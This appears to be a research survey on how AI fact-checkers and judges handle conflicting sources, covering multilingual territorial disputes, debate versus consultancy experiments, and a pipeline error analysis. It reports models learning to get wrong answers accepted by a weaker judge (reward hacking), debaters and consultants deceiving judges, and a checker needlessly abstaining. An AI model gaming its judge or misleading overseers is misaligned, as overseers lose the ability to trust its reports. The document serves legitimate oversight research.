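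Sources may also disagree because they measure different things. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who has the biggest airport?" King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the biggest by land area, and Atlanta's is the biggest by passenger numbers. The disagreement disappears once the answer specifies what "biggest" means.

Sources may also disagree because the matter is disputed and has no neutral answer. Spain governs Ceuta, on the coast of North Africa, and Morocco claims it. Sources can agree on both facts and still disagree about whose city it is, so naming only one country means taking a side.

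Cattan and colleagues had annotators check whether the Google results for each of 458 queries disagreed, and why. They found 297 conflicts. In 115 the answers differed but were compatible, and another 115 reflected conflicting opinions or research findings. Outdated pages explained 62, and misinformation explained five. The researchers chose queries that were likely to produce conflicts, so ordinary searches would give different proportions. Still, a judge that treated every disagreement as an error would have been wrong in about three quarters of these conflicts.

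Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a suitably neutral summary for only 36% of the queries with conflicting opinions, but for 88% when the prompt stated the kind of conflict. It usually erred by presenting only one view or by strongly favoring one of several. The problem may be smaller than these figures suggest. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with their own judges in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* and found that the same model with a plain prompt handled about 90% of all queries suitably, compared with about two thirds in the original study.

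### The same territory in rival languages

Territorial disputes are a convenient test because the rival claimants often speak different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a dataset based on an English Wikipedia list of 251 disputed territories. Each territory has a multiple-choice question, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or Morocco, in English and translated into the main language of each claimant. The dataset has 726 questions in 49 languages.

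For 161 of the territories, Wikipedia's list names a single country in control, and the dataset uses that country as its reference answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the subject has no ground truth. A high score therefore means that a model's answers match Wikipedia's list on who controls each territory, which is a different question from who has the right to it.

GPT-4 named the country that controls a disputed territory 77% of the time when asked in that country's language, and 63% of the time when asked in the other claimants' languages. On average, its answers in any two languages matched 71% of the time. When asked about Crimea in Russian, it chose Russia but mentioned international recognition of Ukraine's claim. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and said that Russia's annexation was illegal.

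Asking GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper narrowed the gap between languages from 14 points to 7, and it then chose Ukraine in both. But this prompt made its answers less consistent on territories with no single controller. GPT-4 had assigned the Golan Heights, which Israel controls but most countries regard as Syrian, to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic. When asked to answer as a peacekeeper, it switched to Syria in Arabic only.

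The test forced GPT-4 to choose one country, so it shows which country the model favours but not whether it would present the matter as settled. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let eleven newer models answer freely, in twelve languages, when asked about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. Only 4.6% of the answers named one claimant without mentioning a rival or a dispute. This is encouraging, but the number of prompts implies that about four in five questions already named two rivals.

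The language of the question still affected who appeared in the answers. Models mentioned Alexander Popov as a possible inventor of radio 85% of the time in Russian and about half the time in other languages. Guglielmo Marconi, his better-known rival, appeared almost every time in every language.

### Adding documents

If a model's memory varies by language, giving it documents might help. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, tested this by pairing the BorderLines questions with the ten top-ranked Wikipedia passages from a search. They varied the languages the search could use and again made the models choose one country.

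In the table, "agreement" is how often a model's answers matched across languages. "Gap" is how much more often, in percentage points, the model named the controlling country in that country's language than in the other claimants' languages. These values come from the paper's full results, which differ slightly from its chart.

| Languages of the documents | GPT-4o agreement | GPT-4o gap | Llama-3 8B agreement | Llama-3 8B gap |
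|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 83% | 9.7 | 71% | 14.7 |
| Question's language | 77% | 8.9 | 71% | 14.8 |
| Question's language and English | 83% | 3.2 | 76% | 10.8 |
| All claimants' languages and English | 85% | 1.8 | 74% | 8.4 |
| English only | 90% | 8.1 | 79% | 3.2 |
| Another language instead of the question's | 79% | 3.5 | 70% | −6.3 |

GPT-4o was less consistent with documents in the question's own language than with none. Documents from every side nearly closed the gap between how often it named the controlling country in that country's language and in the rivals' languages. Llama's gap reversed when the documents were in another language, so it named the controlling country more often in the rivals' languages. With documents in all the relevant languages, the gap for Command-R 7B, another small model, grew from 2 points to 24.

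English documents produced the highest agreement for both models, but if every user receives the English Wikipedia's account, the answers will agree even where that account favors one side. GPT-4o's answer in Chinese assigned the Spratly Islands, which several countries claim, to China when the model had no documents and to Vietnam when it had English passages, although most of those passages were neutral.

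A model can also take a side when the evidence is neutral. In a version of the test that asked for citations, the same neutral English passage about the Spratlys came up for every language. GPT-4o concluded in Vietnamese that the islands belonged to Vietnam, and in simplified Chinese that they belonged to China.

### How a search hides the other side

These tests used real disputes, in which a model may already favour one side. For *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) removed that influence by inventing a festival and a war that no model could have learned about in training. They wrote two conflicting sets of documents about each event, and the two sets about the war took different sides. With translations, there were 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic.

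They tested search and answering separately. They searched the collection with eight embedding models, using 43 questions in each language. On average, 68% of the top ten documents were in the question's language. If the search had ignored language, the share would have been about 20%, assuming each language had the same number of documents.

To test answering, the researchers skipped the search and gave language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the two conflicting accounts directly. They varied the language of each account and checked which one the answer followed:

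| Source of the answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Document in the question's language | 42% |
| Document in another language | 29.6% |
| Both | 8.6% |
| Neither | 19.8% |

The preference for the document in the question's language was strongest for broad requests, such as "tell me everything about the festival", where 57% of answers followed that document and 25% followed the other. It almost disappeared when a question asked for a fact that only one document contained. So a user can get information in the other document by asking for it specifically, but only if they know it exists.

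When neither document was in the question's language, the models tended to follow the one in the more dominant language. They used English documents 49% of the time, German 44%, Chinese 42%, Hindi 41% and Arabic 40%, so the differences are modest. The search models varied more. OpenAI's newer ones usually preferred English, but some from the company Voyage preferred Arabic.

Together, these preferences can make a contested view look settled. Suppose someone asks about Ceuta in Spanish. The search returns mostly Spanish-language pages, and the model writes that the city is Spanish and cites several pages that agree. A grader that also searches in Spanish finds the same pages and returns "supported". Someone who asks in Arabic could get the opposite answer, equally well cited and also graded "supported". Someone who asks in a language with few pages about Ceuta may get an answer based on the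 English pages. In practice, pages often mention the rival claim, which helps, but nothing in this process makes the model or the grader look for it.

English speakers have the same problem. In the BorderLines retrieval test, the search could return passages in the claimants' languages as well as English, but 94% of the passages it returned for English questions were in English.

Coverage calculations do not help here because they assume that each claim is either true or false. If a checker marks "Ceuta is Spanish" as supported in one language and "Ceuta is Moroccan" as supported in another, counting either as a false support means taking a side in the dispute.

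Preferring documents in the user's language is often sensible. *MLAIRE* (2026) points out that people prefer search results in the language of their question. In its tests, models also answered non-English questions more accurately from a passage in the question's language than from an English passage with the same meaning. The preference becomes a problem when passages in different languages differ in meaning. It may also be too strong, as *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models sacrifice some relevance to cite a document in a preferred language.

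### Little-known facts with two accounts

Pan and colleagues built ElephantBench to test whether models can recall both sides of more ordinary disagreements. They started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data, because such pages contain many little-known facts. A language model compared pages on the same subject and flagged pairs that gave incompatible values for the same detail. Another model turned these pairs into questions. An agent then searched the web for independent, authoritative support for each account, and human reviewers checked the results. This left 1,094 of the 8,254 candidate questions.

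The researchers asked 32 models the questions without giving them documents or search. The best, Kimi K3, recalled both accounts on 52.4% of questions and only one on 45.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled both on 45%, and Claude Opus 4.8 on 44%. The prompt told the models to give every value they remembered if reputable sources disagreed. Ordinary users rarely ask for that, so they would probably see both accounts less often.

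Models were more likely to recall both accounts when more pages supported the less common one, and more likely to recall only the common account when more pages supported that one. This is only a correlation, and the page counts come from a public web collection because most developers don't disclose their training data.

Giving both accounts isn't always the best answer. An account counts as "verified" if an authoritative source reports it, even if it is false. A model that gives only the correct tally for the New Zealand bill, 80 votes, therefore gets partial credit because it left out the mistaken 78. Another question asks for Mother Teresa's birth date, which sources give as August 26 or August 27, 1910. The best answers explain that she was born on the 26th and baptized on the 27th, which she regarded as her true birthday.

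A judge with a single reference answer has the opposite fault. Estimates of deaths in the 1918 flu pandemic include 50 million and more than 100 million. If the answer key has only the higher figure, the judge marks "50 million" wrong, because the key doesn't show that good sources also give that figure. It might even reject an answer that gives both, because one of the two contradicts the key. On the 45% of questions where Kimi K3 recalled one account, its score under such a key would depend on which account the key's author happened to choose.

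*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes an audit of a test that took its answers from the database Wikidata. The answer key placed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands, in Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. The audit removed the question. For facts with several valid answers, such as the three founders of a cinema in Tangier, the judge was told to accept any of them.

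### Reporting the conflict or weighing the sources

A judge that can see both accounts still has to decide how to handle them. It could report the conflict, as the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC does with its "conflicting evidence" verdict. This avoids taking a side on Ceuta, but it can give a weak source the same standing as a strong one. Suppose a search returns ten pages about a settled fact, and each page has an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong. At least one page will be wrong about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), so a judge that reported every disagreement would label that share of settled facts as conflicting. Anyone who wanted to cast doubt on a true claim would only need to get one page that contradicts it into the results.

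The judge could instead give more weight to authoritative sources. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models already do this to some extent. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place or organization, each attributed to a different invented source. Overall, the models favored governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This ranking works well for a parliamentary vote, since the official record should outweigh a blog.

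One objection to weighting sources by authority is that it favors those who publish most. A large state can fill the web with official pages and press reports, while a small community on a disputed island may have one local newspaper. Counting pages makes this worse. When Schuster and colleagues showed models a social media user's table twice, every model came to prefer it to the government's table. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. These models were fairly small or older, and stronger ones may do better. Schuster and colleagues also caution that special interests can capture institutions, and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official account. Ranking governments first also can't settle a dispute between two governments.

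The better policy probably depends on the kind of disagreement. A judge can correct a vote count from the official record and ask what "biggest" means. For a disputed territory, it can replace "Ceuta is Spanish" with "Spain governs Ceuta" and "Morocco claims Ceuta", which ordinary documents can confirm. But it first has to recognize the kind of disagreement. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model Khatri and colleagues tested, chose the right one of Cattan and colleagues' five categories 70% of the time.

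The instructions could also lead a judge to dismiss one side of a dispute as misinformation. The prompt that Khatri and colleagues copied from the original study illustrates misinformation with the question "What is the capital of Israel?" It calls a source that answers Jerusalem correct and one that answers Tel Aviv incorrect. Israel declares Jerusalem its capital and its parliament sits there, so Tel Aviv may well be the wrong answer. But most countries don't recognize Israel's claim to the whole city, and BorderLines lists East Jerusalem as a disputed territory.

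## Debate with quotations from a source

Two opposing debaters can help a judge weigh sources by finding the evidence and arguing over it. But when they argue by quoting a text, the result depends on what that text contains.

### The debate game and its one-sided rival

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

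A debate can be short even when the full argument is very long, because the two sides only have to follow the point on which they disagree. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. If Alice claims there are 169, she must also say how many are below 500 and how many are above. At least one of those figures must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

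Debate works because the judge can check the last step of the argument. In an argument about the world, that step is usually a fact that somebody has to look up. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. They therefore let the debaters reveal small parts of material that is too long for the judge to read, provided the debaters can't fake what they reveal.

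To measure how much an opponent adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

### Two experiments with a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) report the two founding experiments with verified quotations. Both experiments used science-fiction stories from the QuALITY reading test and narrowed the answer choices for each question to the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, the arguments and the debaters' quotations. Software marked each quotation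 that matched the story word for word.

Michael and colleagues mostly used human debaters, including 12 students from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

Khan and colleagues used models as debaters. In the main tests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one that a model rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds, and the experimenters told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

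| Judges and experts | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Models judging GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, but in 91% of debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

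These results are old, and the model debaters were weak by today's standards. In the second row, where debate did no better than consultancy, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates had already been quoted, compared with 3% for human debaters.

Having an opponent seems to have helped judges more than seeing more quotations. Human consultants revealed more new text per round than two human debaters did together (402 characters compared with 362), yet judges did worse with consultants. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. The human debaters needed to reveal only 3.5% of the story on average, which is encouraging for using debate on collections too large to read.

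Khan and colleagues' model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Accuracy fell when the researchers ran both protocols without quotations. The judges were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when they could both quote and argue. The story's text favored the correct answer, while arguments gave the debater defending the wrong answer room to mislead the judge.

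### What made the quotations useful

The quotations worked this well because the story was complete and contained the answer, and both sides could search it. Fact-checkers can't count on any of these conditions.

A story is complete in a way that a news archive never is. If nothing in it gives the captain a brother, a debater who says "my opponent can't quote a word about a brother" has made a good argument. The argument relies on the closed-world assumption that whatever the source doesn't state is false, which is reasonable for a finished work of fiction. But if the last chapter is missing, genuine quotations can favor the wrong answer. Suppose chapter three reports the captain's death and the missing chapter reveals that he faked it. The debater who says he died has a verified quotation, while the debater who says he lived has none.

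Debate can also fail when both sides have equal access to sources. Michael and colleagues discuss critics of adversarial courts, who complain that prosecutors have more money than defenders and better access to forensic laboratories and the crime scene. Having the same model argue both sides removes that imbalance, but two copies with the same search engine will tend to miss the same pages, so the evidence can still be incomplete. If only one side finds anything, the debate becomes much like a consultancy, and dishonest human consultants fooled Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time.

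A debater that can search the source may also fail to find the right passage. When Khan and colleagues' human judges reached a wrong verdict, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations. Those stories were only about 7,000 tokens long (roughly 5,000 words), and Khan and colleagues leave open whether the method would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature.

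The last condition is that the text settles the question. Both experiments used questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, but Michael and colleagues' debaters still rated the official answer as completely arguable about 10% of the time. On such questions the judge had to guess which answer the question writer had in mind. If there were no question writer, the judge would have no intended answer to guess.

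A debater who can only quote documents has difficulty showing that something didn't happen, because there is no sentence to quote for it. A small experiment in the original debate proposal shows a similar difficulty. Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which handwritten digit, drawn in white on black, was in an image. The debaters took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that couldn't see the image, but they could reveal only pixels with some white in them. When the debaters revealed six pixels, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% for six random pixels. The lies that still succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have refuted "8" by revealing a black pixel where an 8 would be white, but the rules didn't allow it.

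### A genuine quotation that settles nothing

In an invented case, the question is whether the nurse Tabitha Oren or the trader Daniel Kesh founded the clinic in the village of Maro. Oren did, by treating patients in her front room for years, but nobody wrote that down. The only document is a newspaper report about the building the clinic later moved into.

1. Kesh's debater quotes the report: "Daniel Kesh opened the clinic in Maro on Saturday." The software finds the sentence and marks it as verified.
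2. Oren's debater has nothing to quote. It replies that opening a building is not founding a clinic, and that a village often asks a prominent trader to cut the ribbon.
3. Kesh's debater answers that the only document anyone has found names Kesh, and that the other side has produced nothing.

Kesh's debater has lied only about the conclusion. The software has matched the quoted words to the report, but it hasn't checked whether "opened" means "founded", whether the newspaper got the story right, or whether anyone would have written about Oren if she were the founder. The test on African companies had a similar weakness, because software could confirm that a quoted sentence was on the page even when the page was about a different company.

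How far should the quotation move the judge? Suppose the judge starts at 50%. A report like this might exist with a probability of 30% if Kesh was the founder, and 20% if Oren was, since Kesh might have cut the ribbon anyway. The probability that Kesh founded the clinic then rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%.

A judge who takes "opened" to mean "founded" might become 95% confident in the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small deduction for each extra round. Before the deduction, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who ends with 40% on Oren scores −1.3, and one who ends with 5% on her scores −4.3.

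Oren's debater usefully brought the judge's confidence in Kesh back down from 95% to 60%. But good arguments could only weaken the quotation. They gave the judge no reason to prefer Oren, so a judge who had to pick one answer would still pick Kesh.

### Results since 2025

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a study closer to ordinary fact-checking in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, with relevant sources to cite. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Debate's advantage was about 15 points for people with mainstream views and about 5 points for skeptics, which was not statistically significant.

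One-sided citation often led judges away from the right answer. In 140 consultancies, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49% of those judges still had the right answer at the end.

COVID-19 is very well documented. The claims came from a dataset whose makers had checked them against journal articles, and Rahman and colleagues kept only those that were verifiable from reliable sources and would not soon go out of date. They also tried the method on climate claims, with AI models as judges, but climate science has an enormous literature too. These tests show that debate can help people who distrust good evidence, but not whether it can help where there is no good evidence.

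In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate without a hidden text. The debates covered scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Across all judges, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When groups voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

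The results for model judges were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, so a judge that already knows the answer can evidently be persuaded to abandon it.

Debate can therefore help people even without verified quotations. But the topics, though unfamiliar to the public, were documented. Several models got about 85% or more right before reading any debate, so their training text probably covered the answers well.

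*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, suggests why only some model judges benefit from debate. It tested debate as a source of rewards for training, on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, which could be chance.

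*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Where both conditions held, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable effect.

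Both conditions are harder to meet on a thinly documented subject. If nobody has written about the clinic in Maro, a critic may know no more about it than the judge. A judge can check an objection to a program by working through an input on which the program fails, but has no comparable way to check an objection about who treated the clinic's first patients.

Debate has also helped in training models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept this weaker judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the reward came from the real answers. The researchers had to limit critiques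 to 150 words because in early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at length.

In mathematics, a critic can point to the line where a solution goes wrong. If developers rewarded models for winning debates on undocumented questions, the models might instead learn to find genuine quotations that look relevant. This is a guess, since Kenton and colleagues trained models only on mathematics.

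Style can sway a judge even when all the evidence is true and both sides can use it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective puzzles. The debaters had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an emphasis on first impressions. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

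Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. It could be larger where neither side has a decisive quotation, but they didn't test that.

Having the judge do research does not reliably solve the problem. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias*, people read long answers from GPT-4 and then looked for evidence online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In the other study, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from the same model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

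None of these experiments tested debate on a source from which the researchers had deliberately removed the decisive passage. Khan and colleagues' trial without quotations comes closest, but its debaters could still read the whole story. Researchers could easily run the missing experiment with the same stories by deleting the sentences that settle a question and keeping those that suggest a wrong answer. They could then see whether judges' accuracy falls toward 50% or judges become confident in wrong answers.

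### Who has to prove what

Defenders of debate can reply that a judge needs an opposing debater when evidence is missing. Oren's debater can point out that the report is about a building and that no document names the founder. A consultant arguing for Kesh has a strong incentive to omit both points.

An opponent can also test a claim against documented facts. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass, and Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. A lie has to fit everything around it, so Oren's debater could ask where Kesh was when the clinic saw its first patients. If a shipping record puts him abroad that year, it refutes the claim that he founded the clinic, even if it never mentions the clinic.

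If that fails as well, the judge needs a rule for claims that nobody can prove or refute. Michael and colleagues contrast two such rules. Under the more ambitious one, which comes from the original proposal, a claim stands if the opponent can't refute it. In the picture game, each player may reveal one pixel. If Alice names a pixel's color and Bob doesn't reveal that pixel, the judge can treat that as an admission that she is right, because Bob could have revealed it. On an obscure subject, though, an opponent may be silent because there is no evidence to reveal.

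The more cautious rule is to decide only when one side has given positive proof. A stricter version, common in fact-checking, is to reject every claim that lacks proof.

The earlier example of a hypothetical checker of obscure claims shows what each rule does. Of 1,000 claims, 800 are true. The debaters find support for 30% of the true claims and apparent support for 2% of the false ones. Suppose they can also refute 5% of the false claims and none of the true ones.

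| Rule | True, accepted | True, rejected | False, accepted | False, rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject unless proved | 240 | 560 | 4 | 196 | 0 |
| Accept unless refuted | 800 | 0 | 190 | 10 | 0 |
| Decide only with proof either way | 240 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 746 |

If the judge rejects every claim that lacks proof, it rejects all 560 undocumented true claims, and a model trained on these verdicts would learn not to mention such things. If the judge accepts every claim that hasn't been refuted, it accepts all the undocumented true claims but also nearly all the invented ones. About 81% of the accepted claims are then true, hardly better than the 80% it would get by accepting everything. If the judge decides only when there is proof either way, it avoids both mistakes but leaves three quarters of the claims undecided.

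The judge has no evidence that distinguishes the 560 undocumented truths from the false claims that have neither support nor refutation, so no rule about the burden of proof can separate them. The rule only determines whether the judge rejects truths or accepts falsehoods, and the choice should depend on which mistake is worse. For a claim that a drug is safe, accepting a falsehood is probably worse. For a village history based on its residents' memories, demanding documents could leave almost nothing.

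If any verified quotation is enough to shift the burden of proof, Kesh's debater wins because it is the only one with something to quote. A better instruction would be to count a quotation only once its debater has explained how it answers the question. Neither Kesh's side nor Oren's would then have proof.

Irving and colleagues suggest going further and rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the clinic case, that debater would have to explain why nobody would expect a record, perhaps because the village keeps no register and the nearest newspaper rarely covers it. The opponent could win by producing a register. The debaters would then be arguing about how well the village is documented, which the judge needs to know before drawing any conclusion from the lack of a record.

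Developers have to set the reward carefully, though. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if a debater can win any argument by claiming that nobody can know the answer. Developers would notice if that happened constantly, but they might miss it when a debater made this claim about something that is on record and the opponent had also failed to find it.

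## Finding where a fact-checker goes wrong, and when it should abstain

To find out why a checker returned "not enough evidence", someone has to know which passages settle the claim and follow them through each step. In November 2026 Pavlíček and colleagues did this for 293 claims, checking each first against a small store of known evidence and then against a full collection.

### The claims and the two kinds of store

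The claims come from three public datasets. FEVER has short claims based on Wikipedia, with the sentences that support or refute them. If Wikipedia doesn't settle a claim, the claim is labeled "not enough information". FEVER 2.0 adds claims written to make automated checkers fail. AVeriTeC has claims that people made in public and fact-checkers investigated, with evidence from the web in the form of questions and answers.

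AVeriTeC also has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) instructs human raters to use it only for claims with both supporting and refuting evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a politician's claim that the United States had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions. Emissions were lower in 2017 than in 2007, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018.

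Pavlíček and colleagues used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 and 100 from AVeriTeC. Of these, 228 came with reference evidence, and the other 65 were Wikipedia claims labeled "not enough information". The small stores held only 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0 and, for each AVeriTeC claim, the annotators' own questions and answers. The full collections were 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, an archive averaging several hundred web pages. Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters) judged the claims with both the small stores and the full collections.

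### Errors with the evidence in hand

With the small stores, a single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims. The stores were so small that almost any search would have worked, so the remaining errors had to come from later steps. The system got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had complete evidence.

The most common of these errors was unnecessary abstention. The system returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence supported or refuted, and the judge had received that evidence in 33 of those cases. The judge abstained in 15 of them. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, and the program's validation rules changed that verdict to an abstention.

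One of the 18 was the claim about Labor Day. The judge identified the claim as false and marked the sentence from the search as refuting it, but entered the verdict as "supported". A rule requires every "supported" verdict to have at least one passage that the judge marked as supporting, with a confidence of 0.6 or more. This verdict had none, so the program changed it to "not enough information".

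The rule caught a real contradiction but could only abstain. Four other claims failed in the same way, and taking the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages would have corrected all five. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judge models identical evidence, and eight of them sometimes contradicted themselves like this. The marks pointed to the right verdict in 19 of 27 such cases.

Another rule did more damage, blocking ten verdicts, seven of which were right. If a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second check tested whether the evidence showed who had said what. The check also ran on a claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", because the program took "states" for a verb. Together, the rules lowered the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program would get by answering "refuted" every time.

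The judge's own abstentions mostly reflected a strict standard of proof. When the evidence described a film as science fiction, the judge did not treat that as proof that it wasn't a horror film. It also declined to reject four claims that the evidence traced to satirical or fabricated news, because no passage discussed the alleged event. Human fact-checkers often refute false stories by tracing their source, so a judge this strict will leave many of them undecided. Claude suggested these explanations, and no person validated them independently. The split of abstentions between the judge and the rules is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved replies.

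### What changed with the full collections

With the full collections, accuracy fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. The table shows which claims account for the fall.

| Claims, by correct label | Number | Correct, small store | Correct, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, supported or refuted | 66 | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, not enough information | 34 | 24 | 6 |
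| FEVER 2.0, supported or refuted | 62 | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, not enough information | 31 | 25 | 8 |
| AVeriTeC, supported | 21 | 17 | 14 |
| AVeriTeC, refuted | 66 | 42 | 20 |
| AVeriTeC, not enough evidence | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| AVeriTeC, conflicting evidence | 6 | 0 | 1 |

On the Wikipedia claims, the system was about as good as before when there was evidence to find, but it got worse at recognizing when there wasn't enough. In the small stores, 39 of the 65 claims labeled "not enough information" had no passage on their subject, and the system got only one of those wrong. The other 26 had passages about a closely related claim, and it got 15 wrong. With the full Wikipedia, which has pages on the subjects of all 65, it got 51 wrong, nearly always by declaring the claim supported or refuted.

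This checker abstained reliably when it found nothing, but not when it found related material. That is worrying for obscure subjects, since a search for a little-known person will usually return some page, even if it is about someone or something else. Nobody checked whether the full Wikipedia contained evidence that the annotators had missed, so some of the new verdicts may have been right.

The AVeriTeC result is harder to interpret because both the size of the store and the kind of evidence changed. The small stores held answers that annotators had written with the verdict in mind, while the full collections held raw web pages. Of the 99 claims with cited pages, only 39 had all of those pages in their collection, and the judge received all of them for only six. But pages missing from the collections can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, which was at least as large on the 39 claims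 with every page (from 67% to 33%) as on the other 60 (from 63% to 38%).

Across all three datasets, the system made 90 errors on claims with reference evidence. In 37 cases, some of that evidence was missing from the store, and in 28 the search failed to find it. Selection dropped it in three cases, and the program failed in two. In the other 20, the evidence reached the judge but the verdict was still wrong. These counts show where evidence was missing but don't prove that the gaps caused the errors, since other pages could have settled some of the claims.

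### More searching did not recover the loss

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of searching. In one, the model looked at the passages, named a missing fact and searched again. In another, it planned up to three questions and could follow up on each. In a third, an agent chose its own searches and which pages to read.

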